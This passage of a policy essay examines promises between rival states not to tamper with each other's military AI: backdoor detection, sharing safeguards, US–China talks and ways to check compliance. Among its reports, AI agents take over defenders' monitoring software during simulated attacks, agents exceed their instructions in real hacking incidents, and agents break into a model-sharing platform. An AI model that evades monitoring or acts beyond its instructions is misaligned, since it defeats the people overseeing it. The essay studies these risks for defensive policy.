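Formal verification proves that a program meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers do something similar when they calculate the load a bridge can bear instead of loading it until it collapses.

A typical requirement for an image model is that its answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The verification tool calculates the range of values each part of the network could produce under any such change. If no other answer can score higher than the original within those ranges, the requirement is proven. If the ranges are too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again, which can take a very long time for a large network.

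Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools for verifying neural networks on problems with fixed time limits. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Despite years of progress, the organisers describe the verification of neural networks as "an open problem". Even a finished proof may not settle borderline cases, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers.

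A proof might show that slight changes in brightness never turn a particular picture of a launch into "no launch". The poisoned model could still pass, because the requirement does not cover fires. Fishberg notes more generally that a proof is only as good as its requirements and its assumptions about the world.

It would be more useful for A to prove a property of the short, ordinary program that combines the warnings, such as that an alarm from the radar or the fixed rule always reaches the officers, whatever the model's answer. Existing methods can readily do this. Nobody can do the same for a large language model that summarises intelligence. One reason is that nobody can state mathematically what it means for a summary not to mislead. A government's claim to have verified its military AI is therefore credible for a small component with a precise requirement, but much less so for a large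 model as a whole.

### What safeguards add to a promise

Safeguards can make restraint more attractive by reducing what an attacker gains. In the repeated game described earlier, a country that gives the next round a weight of 0.6 keeps its promise only if the chance of detection is at least 67 per cent. If safeguards reduce the value of cheating from 5 to 4, the required chance falls to 33 per cent.

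But the same safeguards may also make mutual interference less harmful. If they raise the value of mutual interference from 1 to 2, the required chance of detection goes back to 67 per cent, because a state that cheats has less to lose when the deal ends. Safeguards that only limit damage may therefore do little to sustain a promise, although they make a breach less dangerous. Safeguards that expose tampering help more directly because they increase the chance of detection.

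Safeguards also contain accidents and give a victim reason to wait. If A found the backdoor during a crisis, it could switch the model off and still expect to detect any attack, provided that the radar and the fixed rule were not connected to the model. This works only if A's leaders already trust the older systems, which is another reason to practise with them.

### Do safer systems invite heavier reliance?

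Making a system safer could encourage people to check it less. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in every 1,000 decisions and its operators catch nine, so one gets through. Safeguards cut the errors to 2 in 1,000, but the operators grow complacent and catch only one in ten. On average, 1.8 errors then get through, almost twice as many as before.

Fishberg cites crashes of self-driving cars and misfires by the Patriot air-defence system as evidence that people struggle to stay alert for rare failures. However, the experts in a war game by Lamparth and colleagues did not detectably change their recommendations when told that a weapon was more accurate. But one game cannot show how years of reliable service would affect an operator's habits.

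The objection applies mainly to safeguards that improve a model's ordinary performance. A fixed rule that runs alongside the model works even when the operator does not suspect an error. CSET also recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their staff may use a system, so that staff do not treat a good record in one task as a reason to use it for another. Armed forces could also test operators and software together, with planted errors, to find out whether the combination was getting safer.

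### Can anyone show that a model is clean?

No test available in 2026 can prove that a model has no backdoor, but a clean result makes one less likely. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has planted a backdoor in its model, and uses a test that catches 80 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. If the model passes, the chance of a backdoor falls to about 2.3 per cent.

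A second test with the same blind spots would reduce the risk very little. Attackers can also test a backdoor against published detectors and adjust it until it passes. Reese and colleagues mention "cryptographically secure" trojans, which use the mathematics of encryption to make detection extremely hard, and say that defences against them still have to be developed. Their programme also excluded models with more than seven billion parameters, and the leading systems have long been larger than that.

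The objection is right about certification, but some safeguards would still work. The radar and the fixed rule would catch B's missile even if every backdoor test had missed the poisoning. This approach suits missile warning because a rocket is hot, fast and visible to several kinds of sensor. There is no such simple substitute for a language model that condenses thousands of reports for a commander. The closest is a staff with enough people and time to read the reports, but the model was meant to save that expense.

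## Sharing safeguards with a rival

CSET's 2023 brief recommended that the United States develop safeguards with other countries. Even rivals have a reason to cooperate, because neither side in a crisis wants the other's warning system to fail. Supporters of such cooperation often cite the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which the United States told the Soviet Union about at the height of the Cold War, and hope to find an equivalent for AI.

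### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming without the right code, so a thief or rogue officer who doesn't have the code can't set it off. The first versions were fairly simple. Later ones disable the weapon after a few wrong codes, and their designers built them deep into the warhead to keep anyone from bypassing them.

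*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares four cases to examine when the United States shared this kind of technology.

| Country and period | Technology | Ties between the two countries' engineers | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Very weak | Shared the basic idea of the locks |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Recent and fragile | Withheld the locks |
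| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | Withheld the locks but gave other help |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Shared methods for keeping warheads safe and secure |

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a public speech describing the locks on American nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could use the idea without American hardware or blueprints. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite this case as an example of a leading country sharing technology out of self-interest. They note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

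By the 1990s the locks were tied much more closely to the warhead's design, so explaining a lock properly meant discussing the weapon around it. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that the United States and China had already begun to cooperate on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s (Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). Their weapons laboratories started exchanges in the 1990s, but these collapsed at the end of the decade amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs.

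Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that extremists might seize one. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had given Pakistan helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment, but not the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a warhead. The directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992, and their governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in December 1994. Engineers from the two countries then worked together for years.

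Ding argues that countries can share a simple device by sharing the idea behind it, but a complex one also requires know-how that engineers pick up by working together, which they share only with people they already trust. The Soviet case counts against the most obvious alternative explanation, that countries help each other when relations are good, because relations were very bad in 1962.

Politics may still explain much of the rest. The United States was wary of China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Pakistan was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American lawyers worried that helping it would break the treaty. Russia was poor, and the United States badly wanted to keep Russian weapons out of the wrong hands. The trust among American and Russian engineers may have resulted from that political interest as much as it caused the sharing, but four cases are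 too few to tell.

### The fear of a hidden switch

Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. A country can avoid this risk by borrowing only the idea and building the lock itself, as the Soviet Union could in 1962.

The same approach would work for some AI safeguards. If the United States published a program for checking signatures on training data, Chinese engineers could read the code and write their own version. The approach would work badly for a safeguard that is itself a trained model, such as a detector of suspicious activity, because the model could contain a backdoor and no available test can rule that out. A cautious country would instead accept a description of the method and train a detector on its own data.

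A more basic problem with the comparison to nuclear locks is that many AI safeguards exist to keep the rival out, so describing them may show the rival what it has to get past. Nuclear locks protected each country's weapons mainly from its own officers and from thieves, so an American could explain them to the Soviet Union without revealing how to defeat a defence against Soviet attack.

Helping a rival find backdoors also takes away some of a country's own options for sabotage, the same conflict that arose with MAIM. A country that means to keep a promise of restraint loses little by helping, so an offer to help is some evidence of good faith. But the country could still hold back the methods that would expose its best attacks.

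### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues give the most systematic treatment of which safety research rivals could do together. They cover AI in general rather than military AI, and name four ways cooperation can go wrong.

Joint research on safeguards might make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, makes them both safer and more useful. Cooperation might also help the rival more, which particularly worries a country that is ahead. It might expose secrets, such as the weak points of a country's power grid, which researchers need to know to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do. A partner might use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries will use.

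Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
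| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming a claim that somebody has already made. For example, an inspector might check whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, as claimed. This reveals less than an open-ended investigation of the model's training data. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The main danger is that a partner might build a flaw into the checking method and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

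Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They are the easiest area for rivals to cooperate on because drafting them mostly means writing down what everybody involved already knows, and nobody needs access to anyone else's systems. Countries sometimes bend standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese use of telecommunications standards as an example, but consider this the exception.

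A partner could repurpose or tamper with shared infrastructure, such as computers and software for safety research. Sharing evaluations, which test what a model can do, could help a partner improve its own models, because the techniques that bring out a model's best performance in testing also improve it in use. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

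The ratings are informed judgements, and several depend on the partners avoiding sensitive subjects. Protocols are rated a "minimal" risk for exposing secrets partly because the partners could leave out anything related to national security. A restraint commitment for military AI can't do that, because national security is its subject. The four areas would probably still rank in the same order, but the risks would be higher in all of them.

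### What to publish and what to keep secret

Ding's study and the framework can help sort the safeguards described earlier. A country could publish some parts of each safeguard, discuss others with a rival as general principles, and keep the rest secret.

| Safeguard | Could publish | Could discuss as a principle | Should keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of data | File formats and signing methods | Suppliers must sign everything they deliver | Signing keys and the list of suppliers |
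| Hostile testing | Known kinds of attack | Every system faces hostile tests before use | Inputs that still fool the system |
| Backdoor searches | General methods and program code | A suspicious model leaves service until its owner retrains it | Which searches the owner uses and what they miss |
| Independent sensors | The arithmetic of voting rules | One warning channel never depends on machine learning | Thresholds and the sensors' weak spots |
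| Formal proof | Proof tools | A radar alarm always reaches an officer | The code of the working system |
| Incident reports | A standard form | Which kinds of failure deserve a call to the rival | The technical cause, if a rival could reproduce it |

The fallback alarm in the earlier example, which sounded when a hot spot stayed above a fixed brightness for 20 seconds, is the clearest case of the difference between a safeguard's general principle and the details that must stay secret. Suppose A tells B that it has this kind of alarm. B learns that corrupting A's model will not be enough to hide a launch, so it has less reason to try. If A also reveals the 20-second threshold, B can try to build a rocket whose engine burns out in 15 seconds.

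Disclosing the principle can therefore strengthen a defence, and the middle column contains most of what a promise needs. These principles are also simple enough to share just by stating them. An engineer who hears that one warning channel should never depend on machine learning can understand why without help from a foreign colleague.

The middle column also has drawbacks. If B knows that A's last line of defence is a radar, B may target it. B also has only A's word that the channel exists. Some useful help can't be stated as a principle. Tuning a backdoor search for a particular missile-warning model requires access to the model and its data, and experience with searches that failed. By Ding's reasoning, countries would share these only after their engineers had worked together for years.

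### The experience of open cryptography

Cryptographers have long dealt with a similar problem. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a short secret that its owner can easily change, while the method is hard to change and a spy will eventually get hold of it.

The American government eventually followed this advice for its most important cipher. In 1997 the standards institute NIST invited anyone in the world to submit a design. It published the 15 candidates, let cryptographers attack them, and in 2000 chose a design by two Belgians. Three years later the National Security Agency (NSA) approved the cipher, called the Advanced Encryption Standard, for top-secret information, even though any rival could study and use it.

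Open scrutiny also weeds out bad designs. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate in a later NIST competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Governments had not yet adopted it. Bucknall and colleagues cite international cryptographic standards as a precedent for AI, because countries agreed on common frameworks while keeping their own implementations private.

One past failure bears directly on the fear of hidden switches. In 2006 NIST standardised a method of generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain numbers in the standard could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. NIST did not withdraw the method until 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had kept such a secret. Because the standard was public,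 outsiders could find the weakness within about a year, but some companies went on using the method long afterwards.

Kerckhoffs's advice suits ciphers better than AI defences, because most AI defences have no key to stop an attacker from adapting to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences against evasion and found that seven relied on the same weakness. By adapting their attacks, they defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

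The defences were just as weak before anyone broke them, so their failure is a weaker argument for secrecy than it seems. An army that had installed one in secret would have believed itself protected until an enemy found the flaw. The value of secrecy depends largely on how long it is likely to last.

Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose A has a backdoor detector that catches 80 per cent of B's backdoors while B knows nothing about it, and 40 per cent once B has learned how it works. If A publishes the detector, outside researchers find and fix some of its flaws, and it then catches 65 per cent even though B can study it. Let *p* be the chance that B has learned the secret by the time it matters. Keeping quiet catches, on average,

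80 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p* = 80 − 40*p* per cent

This falls below 65 when *p* is greater than 0.375, so A should publish if it thinks B has more than about a three in eight chance of learning the secret anyway.

A secret is more likely to leak the longer it is kept and the more people know it. This favours publishing general methods, which stay in use for years and which many contractors have to understand, and hiding details that A can change every few weeks. These details can work partly like the key to a cipher. For example, A might keep a set of test pictures private, or choose at random which of several detectors to run on a given day. If B learns the choice, A can make a new one. This protects A less well than a key would, because B may find an attack that gets past all the detectors, whereas someone who knows how a good cipher works still has to find the key.

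### Cooperation among allies

Allies already do some of what Bucknall and colleagues consider hard for rivals. In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. A month earlier, an international network of such institutes had run a joint testing trial with software from Britain and Singapore. Joint testing can give a partner privileged access to the model and the testing equipment, which a government would hesitate to give a rival. These exercises involved commercial models, so they are weak evidence of how freely even allies would open their military systems to each other.

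Allies have also agreed on common practices for securing AI. British and American agencies published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023, with the support of agencies from other countries. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, which discusses data poisoning and recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from.

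Anyone in Beijing can read both documents. The agencies evidently decided that helping thousands of friendly companies outweighed the small benefit an attacker gets from knowing what good practice looks like. Much of the "could publish" column is therefore already public, and a rival does not have to negotiate for it. Negotiations could add an assurance that the rival's armed forces follow these practices.

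### American and Chinese exchanges in 2026

American and Chinese AI researchers know each other far better than American and Soviet weapons engineers did in 1962. According to Bucknall and colleagues, scientists from the two countries write more AI papers together than scientists from any other pair of countries, and China has been the United States' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017. But these researchers are mostly academics. The people who build the two militaries' warning systems do not publish together, and trust between university laboratories might not help them much.

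There has been less official contact. The two governments held one AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not agree to resume until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In July, former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument for resuming could not have reassured China, and a Chinese engineer who read it would have good reason to discuss only general principles.

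The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the new dialogue in September. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November and were preparing for it through their economic and trade channel. Bessent said beforehand that he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

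Testing is one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues find harder. But exchanging testing practices is closer to writing protocols, and the risk would rise mainly if the two sides started to test each other's models or compare results on dangerous abilities. The two sides do have some common ground, since China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, all of which also worry American developers. The framework asks developers to check safety during training, but the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that it is guidance, not binding law.

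These talks concern advanced models in general and have mostly left sensitive military questions for later. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expects the two sides to discuss the use of AI in weapons only at later meetings, after they have built some trust (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Mistrust is considerable. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, which China denied. The United States is clearly worried that sharing safeguards might help China more than itself. In November Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but said competition would not affect the understanding on human control (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

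The officers who depend on AI safeguards meet separately from the officials who discuss them. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Officers in these groups would understand what a failed warning system means in a crisis, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that they discussed how to secure one against tampering.

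Unofficial talks fill part of the gap. They can keep experts in contact for a decade, but they don't give anyone the authority to share a design. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites a count of 12 track-two dialogues on AI safety between China and Western countries (Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). R. David Edelman has taken part in one on AI and national security for seven years (Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026)). In the nuclear field, China and the United States jointly opened a security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Official cooperation there has since broken down, but experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the hosts (NTI (2026)).

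Kimmel also polled two groups of experts on 12 possible topics for the official dialogue. One group had taken part in government talks with China, and the other was involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. Both thought cooperation valuable. The former negotiators gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, while the second group was more optimistic about nearly all 12. The negotiators have seen more talks fail, so their scepticism deserves some weight, although past failures on other subjects may be a poor guide to a new one.

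The negotiators' other topic, besides nuclear risk, was using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Kimmel cautions that this work would need close cooperation, but it would suit rivals in other ways. The repairs would be public, so neither country would have to trust a program that the other had built in private. Military systems in both countries probably contain some of the same code. Each repair would also close a possible way in for both countries' hackers.

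## How compliance could be checked

A promise not to interfere with another state's military AI is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. A government keeps the promise by doing nothing, and an inspection that finds no hacking is weak evidence that none took place. The first sign of a breach usually appears inside the victim's own system, so the government making the accusation holds most of the evidence. It may be reluctant to show that evidence, and could even have invented it.

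To establish a breach, investigators must determine separately whether anyone interfered, who did it, and whether a government ordered it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar division for cyber operations by AI systems, with separate findings on whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment.

Uncertainty compounds with each step in tracing an attack to a government. Suppose investigators in country A are 80 per cent sure that somebody tampered with a model. If somebody did, they are 80 per cent sure that the culprits were hackers in country B, and if so, 80 per cent sure that B's government gave the order. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

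### Was there any interference?

Some kinds of interference leave good evidence. If someone has altered a model's weights, the file's hash no longer matches the one its owner recorded when installing it. Intruders may leave behind log-in records, unusual network traffic or their own programs. A jammer has to transmit, so receivers can record the signal and often locate its source.

The available searches may find no evidence of a hidden backdoor. A year without accusations could therefore mean that both countries kept their promise, or that both hid their backdoors well.

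A state could also make the opposite mistake and take an ordinary malfunction for an attack. If A's missile-warning model overlooked launches beside three fires, as in the earlier example, A's engineers would have to check the training data to tell poisoning from an innocent fault. If they found 400 wrong labels, all on pictures with three fires in a row, an accident would be hard to believe. If they found a few dozen wrong labels scattered among many kinds of picture, a tired employee would be the more likely explanation.

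### Who did it, and on whose orders?

Investigators identify hackers by comparing their tools, servers and habits with those in earlier attacks, and governments add what they learn from spies and intercepted messages. This can work very well, but it can also be slow. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) follows the investigation that traced a January 2022 attack on Ukrainian government bodies to Unit 29155 of Russian military intelligence. The United States and its allies did not publicly name the unit until September 2024, which is soon enough to justify ending an agreement but far too late to help calm a crisis.

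Finding the computer that launched an attack does not identify who gave the order. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* quotes the Tallinn Manual, an influential expert restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, the fact that an operation came from a state's government equipment is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that state. Someone else may have taken over the equipment.

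Under international law, an accuser does not always have to prove that a state ordered an attack. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, explains that a state is responsible for what its officials do in that role, even when they exceed their authority. Its example is a military cyber officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission. If private hackers did the same, the accuser would generally have to show that the state had instructed, directed or controlled them. Chatham House (2026) points out that the high threshold for control often makes it difficult to attribute such proxies' actions to a state.

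Negotiators could build on the rule about officials. A promise could make each government responsible for anything its armed forces or intelligence services did to a protected system, whoever gave the order. It could also require each government to stop private hackers once it had been told about them, which is easier to judge than whether the government has a secret relationship with them. A government that wanted to cheat would then have a reason to use proxies, but to keep using them it would have to break the requirement to stop them.

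International Law Blog (2026) argues for going further. In its view, the law is shifting from what decision-makers intended to what their operations caused and what they could reasonably have foreseen, partly because AI makes intentions hard to reconstruct. Applying this standard to a promise of restraint would avoid much of the argument about motive, but it could also turn a careless accident into a breach. A milder version would require a state to stop and explain any harmful effect, but would call it a breach only if the evidence pointed to a deliberate act.

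### Cheap attacks and borrowed habits

A difficult break-in is becoming weaker evidence of a rich and skilled attacker, often a government. In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported on a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack, with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra started with no login credentials, only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research computers. It did original security research and built some of its own tools. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

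Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the model reach internal systems that it should have had to break into. An attacker today would need access to a model without its safeguards. That may soon be easier, since the institute expects that models anyone can download could have comparable abilities in 2027 (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*).

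AI can also help attackers imitate somebody else. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told an AI agent to behave like one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea, using public descriptions of each group's methods. They ran 20 experiments on two simulated networks, each defended by another AI agent with a 30-minute head start. On the company network, where every attack succeeded, 55 to 80 per cent of the attackers' techniques matched the published profile of the group they were imitating.

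Balassone and colleagues, most of whom work for a security company, conclude that identifying attackers by their techniques no longer works. That seems too strong, because matching a published list of techniques is easier than fooling an analyst who also has intercepted messages or a source inside the group being imitated. Moreover, in eight of the ten successful attacks, the agent took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to send commands, a technique that appears in none of the five profiles. A pattern like this may help investigators recognise the AI model, but not the people using it.

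Neither result is strong evidence about the best-protected military networks. All ten attacks on the military network in *Synthetic APTs* failed or ended in stalemate, although the attacking model, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several generations old. The number of plausible suspects is therefore growing quickly for attacks on a contractor that labels military photographs, but more slowly for attacks on a missile-warning centre with no internet connection. This is one more reason to start with a narrow promise.

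AI agents can also exceed their instructions, and Just Security cites recent hacking incidents as real-world evidence of this. A government that denies ordering an attack may therefore be telling the truth even if its own software carried it out.

### What openness costs

A government suspected of breaking the promise could try to clear itself by letting inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments seldom do. Inspectors have to see enough to make cheating risky. But if they see too much, they learn how to attack the country they are inspecting, and their government may use that knowledge rather than keep the deal.

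In their model, a deal that needs inspections is possible only if

*minimum openness that deters cheating ≤ maximum openness that is safe*

Inspections can work only if the access needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected state can safely allow. Both amounts can be expressed as the chance of detecting a breach. If inspections must catch 30 per cent of breaches to deter cheating, and the state can safely allow enough access to catch 50 per cent, any level between the two will do. If the safe maximum is only 20 per cent because other secrets are kept in the same building, no level works. The minimum needed for deterrence rises when cheating is likely to succeed quickly or would bring a large advantage. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness did no military harm, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

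Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have revealed how to reach him. He had reason to fear this, since the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

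Checking a promise not to interfere with military AI could require both countries to reveal secrets. To show that it had not attacked country A, country B would have to open the offices of its hackers, whose tools depend on software flaws that are valuable only while secret. Many of those tools may be meant for other countries, and B could lawfully keep them. To prove that it had been attacked, A might have to hand over its model, its training data and an account of how it found the tampering, which B could use to prepare a better attack.

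Detecting a violation is less of a problem than proving one, because A can monitor its own computers without B's permission. Coe and Vaynman call a deal that each side can check on its own a "closed" deal, and they find that governments have made these more readily than deals with inspectors. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could watch being built, but not aircraft or armies. A can therefore make cheating riskier for B by monitoring its own computers better, without revealing anything to B. It needs B's cooperation only to convince others, or when it is unsure itself.

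### Measuring missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Early in the negotiations, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but they came to fear what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories, and the later proposal gave inspectors much less access.

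The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s at former SS-20 bases, and both missiles travelled in sealed canisters, so the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons that nuclear warheads give off, since three warheads produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both missiles at Soviet bases while Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. These measurements became the standard for later inspections.

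From then on, inspectors placed their detector outside each canister and compared the result with the standard. If the two differed by no more than 50 per cent, they accepted the missile as permitted. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened regardless of the readings. If one of nine canisters held a banned missile, the random check alone would find it 11 per cent of the time, which is about the chance of detection that deterred a patient government in the repeated game described earlier.

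The detector showed how many warheads were inside without requiring anyone to reveal how they worked. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but research into the inner workings of AI models is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Even a perfect detector for AI would not show who was responsible, and an inspection that found no violation would soon be out of date. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state can update its software after the inspectors leave far more easily than it can build another missile.

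### What the proposed tools would show

Researchers have designed many ways to check compliance with agreements about AI, mostly for rules on how countries develop powerful models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. Devices attached to the cables between chips could check that the traffic matches the work a data centre has declared, and power meters could check that the declared work accounts for all the electricity the centre uses. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

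The six methods are meant for checking projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, but interference can require far fewer resources. The median break-in at the AI Security Institute cost less than a night in a hotel room, and an attacker can write 250 poisoned documents on a laptop. A system that accounted for almost every chip in a country could still miss both kinds of attack.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds inspections of data centres and sealed computing environments where someone could test a model without seeing its weights. A state could also keep tamper-evident logs, in which each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If B's military hackers kept such a log and B gave A the latest hash every day, B could not secretly rewrite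 the record after an accusation, but it could still run an operation from a computer that kept no log.

| Tool | What it could establish | Could it show that a state had refrained from attacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which programs ran on those chips | Only for attacks that used them |
| Cable monitors and power meters | Whether a data centre's large jobs match its declaration | No, because an attack is too small to notice |
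| Data-centre inspections | Where chips are, and roughly what they are for | No |
| Sealed test computers | Whether a particular model passes an agreed test | No, but they could help a victim show tampering |
| Tamper-evident logs | That nobody changed the record afterwards | Only if the log is complete |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What people did and who ordered it | Partly |
| Intelligence work | Plans, orders and tools | Partly |

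Only methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, can help establish who gave an order. They need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the results depend heavily on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Few people are likely to know about an act of interference, which makes a leak less likely. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. If 500 people know, as they might in a secret project to train a large model, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will talk within a year. For a team of 20 hackers, the chance is 18 per cent. The real figure may be much lower, because hackers in an intelligence service are selected for discretion and face prison if they talk.

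The technical tools are not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to get around the chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they examined need years of work.

A promise can still survive without formal verification. Scharre and Lamberth list several agreements that have none, including the 1925 ban on using poison gas, and conclude that success depends on whether states can observe compliance by some means. Gas on a battlefield is easier to observe than a backdoor, so the 1972 ban on biological weapons may be a better comparison. It also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it.

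### How a joint inquiry could work

A government that suspects interference may learn more by investigating with its rival than by accusing it. In 2026, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The company could reconstruct what the agents had done but could not tell where they came from. OpenAI had separately noticed strange activity in one of its own tests. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

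Two governments could adapt the procedures of the INF Treaty to check compliance, for example when one government's missile-warning model fails to report a test launch and that government suspects the other of attacking the model.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** A copies the model, its training data and its logs, and sends B a hash of each copy, perhaps through a channel like the new American and Chinese one for AI incidents. The hashes reveal nothing about the contents but prevent A from changing them later. B does the same with its records for the period in question.
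2. **Agree on narrow questions.** One might be whether the model's weights have changed since A installed it. Another might be whether any of ten suspicious network addresses appears in B's records. The two sides also agree on the possible answers, including "cannot tell".
3. **Check the equipment.** A supplies several identical computers, and B picks some to take apart and one to use. Under the INF Treaty, the host country examined the inspectors' equipment and kept it in a store that opened only when both sides were present, according to the treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS reproduces.
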